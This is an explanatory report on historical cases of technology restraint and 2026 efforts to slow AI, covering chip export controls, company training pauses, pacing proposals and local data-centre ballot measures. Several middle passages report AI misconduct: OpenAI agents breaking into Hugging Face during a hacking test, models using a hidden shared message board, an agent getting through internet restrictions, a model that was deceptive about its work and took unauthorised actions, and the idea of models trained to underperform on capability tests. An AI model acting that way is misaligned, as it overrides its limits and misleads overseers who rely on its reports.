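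Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective droplets high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Opposition has helped stop even small outdoor trials, including a British balloon test called SPICE in 2012 and Harvard's SCoPEx, which ended in 2024. *Efficacy of AI Activism* gives rough guesses for the influence of protest: 30–60% for SCoPEx but only 10–30% for SPICE, which also ran into a patent dispute. No company could collect the benefits of geoengineering, because they would be spread across the world, but the cost is low enough that one determined country could end the restraint by itself.

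Mirror life is the most recent case. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making such cells, called for a stop to research aimed at creating them unless someone could show the cells would be safe. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so researchers have given up very little so far, and nobody has had a real opportunity to break the stop.

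### What the lasting stops share

| Case | Immediate profit | Who could do it | Can violators hide? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Modest | Large utilities | No | Coal and gas | National slowdown |
| Recombinant DNA | Low at first, then high | A few laboratories | Fairly easily | None | Seven-month pause |
| Germline editing | Low | Many laboratories | Until a birth | Embryo testing | One known breach |
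| Biological weapons | None | Many states | Easily | Other weapons | Taboo, with a huge secret breach |
| Supersonic flight over land | Low | A few manufacturers | No | Ordinary jets | Cap for over 50 years |
| Geoengineering | None | Many states | Not at large scale | Cutting emissions | No large-scale use so far |

The stops that lasted mostly involved technologies that offered little immediate profit and had a tolerable substitute. It also helped if few actors could use the technology and violations were easy to see. The pause on recombinant DNA was the shortest, and that technology had no substitute and soon became the basis of an industry. But six cases can't show which feature matters most, particularly when the features were identified from those same cases.

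Governments sometimes stop a technology even when it is highly profitable. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out profitable chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, though manufacturers could develop replacements. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which argues that the world should be able to halt dangerous AI, cites the protocol as a precedent. It acknowledges that similar cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, and that AI may need more monitoring.

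**Profit.** By this test, general-purpose AI is a very poor candidate for restraint. Maas observes that restraint was easier when a technology needed a long development programme with no profitable uses along the way. AI companies can sell the result of nearly every step, and the industry already takes in almost $300 billion a year. Humanoid robots are not yet profitable, so stopping them now would mostly eliminate profits that investors hope to make later. Ordinary industrial robots have been paying for themselves for decades.

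**Capable actors.** Few companies can train a frontier model, and all of them depend on a handful of chip suppliers. In this respect AI is easier to stop than biological weapons. But falling costs keep increasing the number of capable actors, and secrecy can limit that number only for a while. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Toby Ord, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Many companies can build robots, which makes a worldwide ban hard but a local ban little harder.

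**Visibility.** Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing. According to AI Impacts, it soon becomes clear when somebody is building a nuclear reactor, but training an AI may look the same from outside as updating a search engine. Robots are easy to spot on a pavement but harder to find inside a private factory.

**Substitutes.** People can do most of the work that robots are meant to do, so a local ban on robots is bearable except where workers are scarce, as in elder care. For AI, the available substitutes depend on what is banned. A ban on all general-purpose AI would take away tools that many companies now rely on. A cap on new frontier models would leave today's models in use, and they would keep getting cheaper. Today's models would be a decent substitute for most customers, but not for an army that expects its rival to have something better.

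### The argument for muddling along

Ordinary regulation made new nuclear plants in the United States too expensive to build, while the rest of the economy carried on growing. AI Impacts uses this case to answer the many people who assume that stopping AI would require something close to a world police state. In its thought experiment, somebody in 1978 is told that no new nuclear plants will be built in the United States until 2023. That person might predict a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship.

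The essay argues that this could happen to AI. Innovation tends to cluster in a few cities, and when regulation destroys a cluster, the work usually doesn't move abroad. For example, countries that are building nuclear reactors still use designs from before 1970. Stopping an invention is also easier than stopping others from copying it once it exists. For AI, regulators could watch the few companies that supply advanced chips, and if money and talent left the field, progress in algorithms should slow as well. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence is for pauses of about 50 years.

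This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a dictatorship could stop AI, but it is weaker evidence on whether ordinary governments would want to. AI's yearly revenue is nearly 20 times the $16 billion that AI Impacts thinks America could save with cheaper nuclear power. Revenue and savings aren't the same thing, but the gap is very large. The essay's answer, that policymakers can't tell the promises made for AI from the hype around other technologies, was more convincing in 2023 than it is now.

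Rivalry also makes AI harder to stop than nuclear power. When the United States made reactors expensive, it paid more for electricity but kept its nuclear weapons, so no rival gained a military advantage. A general-purpose AI model can both write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network, so a country that regulated its companies out of the field would lose both uses.

An accident could change what governments want. Klee predicts that an AI mishap will do to AI what Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, delaying human-level AI by decades. He expects China to follow, because its government has sacrificed economic growth when it thought its control was at risk, as in its crackdown on large technology companies. The argument about China is plausible, but the nuclear precedent is weaker than Klee suggests, because utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three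 Mile Island, while AI companies can't build data centres fast enough.

### Why a simple base rate misleads

Dividing the number of successful stops by the number of attempts gives an unreliable rate, because both numbers depend on what people remember. Maas argues that we undercount restraint because we pay little attention to technologies that nobody built, or assume that they never could have worked. Arms control failures, by contrast, are easy to remember.

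Failed attempts to stop civilian technologies are easy to forget, because the technology becomes ordinary. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the main restrictions in 1896, and few people now think of cars as a technology a government tried to hold back. Someone looking for examples of restraint would also have little reason to record the many proposals that never became law.

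The apparent success rate can depend heavily on which attempts historians remember. Suppose there had been 100 serious attempts to stop a technology, and ten had worked. If historians remembered 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they would list eight successes and 18 failures, a success rate of 31%. If they remembered 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, they would list two successes and 72 failures, a rate of under 3%.

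The answer also depends on what counts as a stop. Opponents of American nuclear power succeeded if stopping a technology in one country is enough, but not if the stop must be worldwide. A block on AI would require everyone capable of developing it to hold back for years. Human cloning, germline editing and large-scale geoengineering come closest to meeting that standard, and none of them offered anyone a quick profit.

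## What have governments and AI companies done to slow AI, and with what effect?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed it, but no laboratory paused. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not complying with its request. A month later Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4.

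Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive much, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers would learn a great deal from today's models.

The letter delayed nothing. Some later measures did stop something:

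| Who acted | What stopped | For how long | Estimated delay to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Exports of the most advanced AI chips to China | Since October 2022 | Several months, for Chinese developers only |
| US government | Use of Anthropic's two most advanced models | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | No estimate |
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June 2026 | No estimate |
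| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, but a successor came out in November 2026 | Weeks at most, for customers |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November 2026 | 2–3 days |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | 2–4 weeks, if it continues |

A letter by laboratory staff, a White House accord and three proposals in Congress also made news in 2026, but none has stopped anything yet.

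### Chips for China

The United States imposed broad controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the new rules judged chips by their performance per unit of area instead of how fast they exchanged data with other chips. They also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch chips that reached China indirectly.

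Chinese companies could still rent time on AI chips they couldn't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. This appeared to be legal, and the Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

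A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to use the controlled chips if it gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than a set amount of computing power. The computing power of linked data centres is counted together, and the rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

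The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Meta used more than 20 times as many to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% of their top speed, 750 chips would take about a year to do 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. A Chinese company could perhaps rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected data centres, but that would help it more with serving customers than with one huge training run.

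Courts may strike down the rule. The Commerce Department had lobbied for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one. It now says its 2023 rule has always covered rented chips.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the best estimates of how far China is behind. Judging by release dates, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The article adds about two months because American companies often hold back their strongest models for a while, and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. That should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks Chinese developers recover about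 half of it through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the controls' effect. A sixteenfold gap in compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. American companies also have more money, so the controls are not the only cause of the gap. If Chinese developers would otherwise have had a quarter of the American total instead of a sixteenth, which is a guess, the controls set them back by two doublings, or six and a half months. The delay would be about half that if distillation lets them recover half of any lead.

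The November rule could add to this. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around those defences. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see a coding agent's actions even when the company hides the model's reasoning, and that Chinese developers can train on those actions.

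All this slows Chinese developers without slowing the frontier, which American companies set.

### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

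This is the clearest case so far of a government stopping frontier AI, and it required no new law. But the order stopped only the use of two finished models. It didn't prevent Anthropic from working on new ones, and the company released several more before the end of the year.

The order may have had a larger effect on how companies release models. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, while disclaiming any licensing requirement. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose two products has a strong reason to volunteer, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice.

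Outsiders can't measure how much delay the framework causes. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it. If every model waited the full 30 days, customers would get each one a month later, but its developer could use it for research in the meantime. ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count longer holds before release as pacing. Such holds could still slow Chinese developers, who would have to wait longer for new models to distil.

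### Brussels and Congress

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models that could pose "systemic risk", including any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models and protect them from theft, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining noncompliant developers in August 2026. These duties can make a launch slower and more expensive, but they don't limit how capable a model may be.

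The United States has no comparable law. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Its terms amount to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

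Three proposals before Congress would go much further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company could release an advanced model.
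- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Only the last of these would allow a true speed limit, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers. Even that schedule is optimistic, because unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce this one.

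In June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* about this mismatch in speed. He compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to say hello.

### A letter, an essay and two refusals

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. Unlike the 2023 letter, theirs didn't request a pause. thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that waiting to build those tools until the world needed them would be too late. The same post quotes OpenAI agreeing that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

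People became more alarmed when they learned what OpenAI's models had been doing. During a test of their hacking skills, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators then found that OpenAI had been training models for months without anyone noticing that they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, according to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

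Amodei gave that incident as one of his two reasons for writing *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
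2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some kinds of agreement would be legally difficult without the government's help.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the proposal, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. The two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were hostile. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

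Both reactions had some basis. Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China, so the newspaper was right that the plan would preserve an American lead. Trump worries that a slower America would lose that lead, but ChinaTalk argues that it probably wouldn't, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and compute has diminishing returns. By the Institute for Progress's figures, American companies that gave up half their research compute would lose a little over three months of a lead that is now at least seven months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat without a deal. Its argument supports a delay of months but offers little support for one of several years.

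### What the companies stopped

The first big interruption was at OpenAI, which in October paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A week later it cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to take unauthorised actions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

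OpenAI kept the base model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for an upgrade. Altman said that cancelling a model that would have been bad for users was a normal part of business, which seems fair. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a release, but a model that failed those tests might also have failed commercially.

thezvi suggested that Anthropic, which then had the best model, should return the favour by releasing no new top model before the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about a week before OpenAI's new models.

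On 30 November, Anthropic delayed pretraining and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. No incident prompted the pretraining delay, according to WPXI, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

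In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that some would have much effect. Companies can already write one risk report to satisfy a law and another that they actually use, and thezvi thinks Anthropic has done so in California.

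### How six weeks became two or three days

Amodei called the training delay substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The model produces a wide range of possible futures, so the group reports the median time by which the delay postpones AI reaching a given level. The important assumption is that only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments, improve existing models with reinforcement learning and use those models as assistants. The company loses only the extra progress it would have made by having the new model six weeks sooner.

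Two or three days is 5–7% of 42 days. One simple way to get that result is to assume that research goes about 6% slower for six weeks without the new model.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A broader reason for caution is that the group's model had just failed to predict how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But even an estimate five times as large would be only about two weeks, and would apply only if Anthropic would otherwise have got there first.

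The 14-day wait should slow AI more because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model. Suppose reaching some milestone takes three more models, each helping to build the next. The three waits would delay the milestone by 42 days if research depended entirely on the newest model, but the actual delay would be shorter because people and older models would keep working. Lifland estimates that a permanent policy of 14-day waits would delay AI that can replace all human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

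A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone those milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Lifland calls the assumptions generous because the rule would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He would prefer a much longer wait because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

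In July, the AI Futures Project proposed options for restricting AI research itself. One would make companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To discourage companies from labelling ordinary research as safety work, the group would make them publish the safety results and nearly all the code, which competitors could then use. Another option would let companies use AI to help with AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. The group thinks the government could impose some version of these rules with very little preparation.

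### Which number should a limit use?

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would agree on the limit and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to measure how far AI exceeds human ability.

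Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss. It equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, so OpenAI's recent loss of 0.76 on its own code is a perplexity of about 2.14, roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from just over two equally likely options. A perplexity limit would forbid training a model below some value. This is attractive for a regulator because perplexity is a single number that takes little compute to measure, and a developer can predict it fairly well before starting a large training run.

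Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models support his point. An agreement among the laboratories never to train a model with a loss below 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable.

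A limit on benchmark scores would avoid this problem, but a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project recommends that auditors use some private tests and check the company's research for signs of such training. It also prefers limits on compute, which are easier to verify than judgements about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't agreed on a numerical limit, so their exchange hasn't slowed AI development yet.

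### Why would a company slow itself down?

In October 2025 David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. In this view, Anthropic talks about danger because strict rules would hurt smaller competitors and because frightening technology sounds valuable.

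Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed. After many years of covering companies, he judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark meant what they said. Some harsh critics accept this too, including the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are truly worried. He said this makes the company hypocritical, since its existence reassures others that building AI is acceptable.

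The events of 2026 fit either reading. Anthropic said it probably gave up "a significant chunk" of its lead by holding Mythos back for four months, which is hard to explain as marketing. But Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to postpone selling shares. The company's stock market debut on 19 November raised $81 billion. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may explain only part of the rise. Still, investors don't seem to have expected the six-week delay to cost the company much.

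Amodei can be sincere and still choose the kinds of caution that require the least sacrifice. The delay to Mythos is the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice more. Anthropic would face a harder test if it had to hold back a profitable model for months while OpenAI was ahead.

### Could outsiders check?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for the training run, and that outsiders won't necessarily know when it starts. It adds that the company alone decides when its security is good enough.

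The delay probably did happen, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in a document where lying is illegal. That document, filed on 26 October before the company sold shares, described a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk. Part of the announcement five weeks later was therefore not new.

The 14-day wait is harder to verify. Anthropic decides which projects count as exempt safety research, and much work on AI could plausibly be classed either way. Embedded evaluators could inspect the records, but thezvi reports that companies haven't given them everything an employee can see, because the companies also have trade secrets to protect. Amodei compares these evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside. Karpf objects that those officials have the power of the state behind them, while an evaluator who finds a broken promise at Anthropic can only report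 it.

Evaluators could easily fix part of this by publishing the planned and actual start dates of each large training run, which would give competitors very little to copy.

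## What have voters, unions and cities managed to stop?

Most people who fight data centres, dock cranes or driverless cars are worried about electricity bills, noise, jobs or traffic, and few are trying to slow AI itself. They have still stopped things that no AI safety law has affected. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centres by 86% to 14%. The ban applied to at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

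### Counting the stopped data centres

The most quoted figure comes from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months. Data Center Watch's public summary gives no method, and it combines blocked and delayed projects, so a project delayed by two months counts as much as one that was cancelled.

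Later counts cover only cancellations, and they differ. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites the data service Heatmap Pro, which found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of investment by the end of September after sustained local opposition. About half of that came in the third quarter. For that quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites the firm Relae's count of 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

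Heatmap Pro's total for the quarter is twice Relae's. The two firms may disagree about which projects opposition stopped, and a few large projects can change the total a lot, since the 16 that Relae counted average $4 billion. Heatmap Pro thinks its own figure is too low, because planned investment is public for only about 60% of projects.

Data centre projects also fail for reasons other than opposition. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (February 2026) reported a forecast that shortages would delay 30–50% of the projects planned for 2026. A developer that can't get electricity may well withdraw after an angry public meeting, and a tracker could then list opposition as the cause.

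Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, gives the clearest split between cancelled and delayed projects. It found 186 projects in trouble among those due to start construction between 2025 and 2027, of which developers had cancelled about 132 and put 54 on hold. These totals don't show how many cancelled projects reappeared in another town, though some projects certainly move. *US midterms*, by Thornton and Ford, describes how Applied Digital considered Fargo, North Dakota, for a large campus, then switched abruptly to Harwood, a nearby town of about 800 people.

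The upward trend in data center cancellations is more reliable than any single total. Heatmap Pro found that local opposition led to two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. National Law Review (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them.

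Another common figure, 46 of 47, covers the whole year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) attributes it to the election website Ballotpedia, which had found at least 50 measures on 2026 ballots, 47 of them decided by 4 November. Six of those 47 were therefore not among the 41. Ballotpedia (2026) had recorded four decisions by 11 August, all for tighter limits, so two more presumably followed before November. The consultancy Redbud counted 45 measures on election day, 44 of which went against data centres. Redbud may have counted separately some ballots that Ballotpedia combined, since Wilmington, Ohio, alone held four referendums on four pieces of land.

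Harwood is the exception in all three tallies. Voters there rejected a measure to add extra reviews for big industrial projects by about three to one. Applied Digital had been building its campus for a year by then, and a town councillor warned that the company might take its site out of the city limits if the measure passed, which would have left the town with the data centre next door but without the tax revenue.

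Some reports wrongly described the other 40 results as bans. The measures vary a lot, as a few from Ohio show. The vote shares come from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Place | What voters approved | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbard | A ban on all data centres | 76% |
| Urbana | A ban on those above 7.5 megawatts | 77% |
| Piqua | A ban on those above 25 megawatts | 67% |
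| Grove City | A citywide vote on any project that is very large or uses a lot of power or water | 54.6% |
| Perry | Noise limits, and a bond from developers who want tax incentives | 87% |

A 25-megawatt limit was the most common approach, particularly in the Midwest. It allows an ordinary data centre but not one that trains frontier models. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B already needed about 27 megawatts in 2024. Other towns adopted pauses of around 180 days so that officials could write new rules. A much stricter Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

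Most of these rules don't apply to projects that already have permission. In many states, a developer with final approvals has "vested rights" to build under the rules in force when it got those approvals. WVXU expects Ohio projects with permits, or already under construction, to go ahead largely as planned. Projects at an earlier stage have less protection. Wilmington's voters reversed the rezoning that a proposed campus depended on, and Piqua aimed its limit at a 1.4-gigawatt campus planned by Meta.

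The measures directly affect only 1.6–1.9 GW among projects of known size, according to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* by Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects. Cleanview's figures imply a national pipeline of about 387 GW, so the measures directly affect less than 0.5% of it.

Their effect on politicians could be much larger. Piqua's voters removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, and Urbana's removed their mayor. That could make officials elsewhere more wary of voting for a rezoning.

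### What the polls measure

Opinion turned quickly against data centres. In a Heatmap Pro poll in August 2026, 75% of Americans said they would oppose one near their home. A year earlier, they had been about evenly split. A Quinnipiac poll in September put opposition among voters at 72%. Other polls got lower figures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, and an Ohio poll in which 55% were opposed.

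All of these questions were about a nearby data centre. Someone can object to a noisy data centre that raises electricity bills and still use a chatbot every day, so the polls are poor evidence that three quarters of Americans want AI development to stop. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports a more relevant NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and voters weren't asked what they wanted done about either.

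### From towns to states

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed one in July, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026).

The Texas pause matters more, because developers plan to build 88.4 GW there. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new data centres on the state's main electricity grid until regulators had audited the projects' power and water use, tax breaks and ownership. The pause was narrower than the halt to all new construction that Reason described. WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) points out that some developers avoid the grid by generating their own power, and that the grid doesn't cover the whole state. El Paso, which has attracted several large data centres, is outside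 that grid. Abbott extended the pause to state permits in September, but builders still started a 450-megawatt building for Microsoft in Abilene in October.

Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on new data centres until the state passed stronger laws. By Cleanview's count, nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the national total.

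The governors promised conditional pauses, not bans, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio, so 41% of the pipeline isn't necessarily blocked. The pledges also target new construction, which puts the roughly 57 GW that builders have already started less at risk. Cleanview expects the details to be settled in 2027, when state legislatures meet, and says the pauses could last months or years.

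### The national moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would do much more than any local measure. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

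Under the bill, construction or upgrading of such sites could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work already under way. The ban on upgrades might also prevent companies from replacing old chips with better ones in existing buildings. Existing data centres could keep running, and the bill does not forbid training new models in them.

The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and let the affected communities refuse them. Some of these conditions are so broad that opponents of AI could argue indefinitely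 that Congress hadn't met them.

To keep the work from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present is probably every country.

The House version had nine co-sponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. On 17 November a group of House Democrats, including two newly elected members, urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the floor.

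Democrats won both chambers in November, so the bill's chances in committee have improved. But its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. President Trump says communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", and overriding his veto would take two thirds of each chamber, far more support than the bill has.

### What builders are still building

Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports that the company tracks about $3 trillion of American data centre projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. The $260 billion of cancellations that Heatmap Pro reports equals about 9% of that.

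The comparison is rough because the two firms keep different lists and developers announce far more than they build. When Abbott ordered his audit, companies had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak demand. Reason notes that when the utility Exelon introduced rules to filter out applicants who weren't serious, its expected data centre load fell by 40%. Some of the projects that opponents defeated would therefore never have been built anyway. But if much of the $3 trillion would never have been built either, opponents have stopped more than 9% of what developers would otherwise have built.

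Satellite images avoid this problem because they show what builders have started. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that work began on 8.4 GW of capacity from July to September, down 28% from the spring record. The number of buildings fell from 96 to 65.

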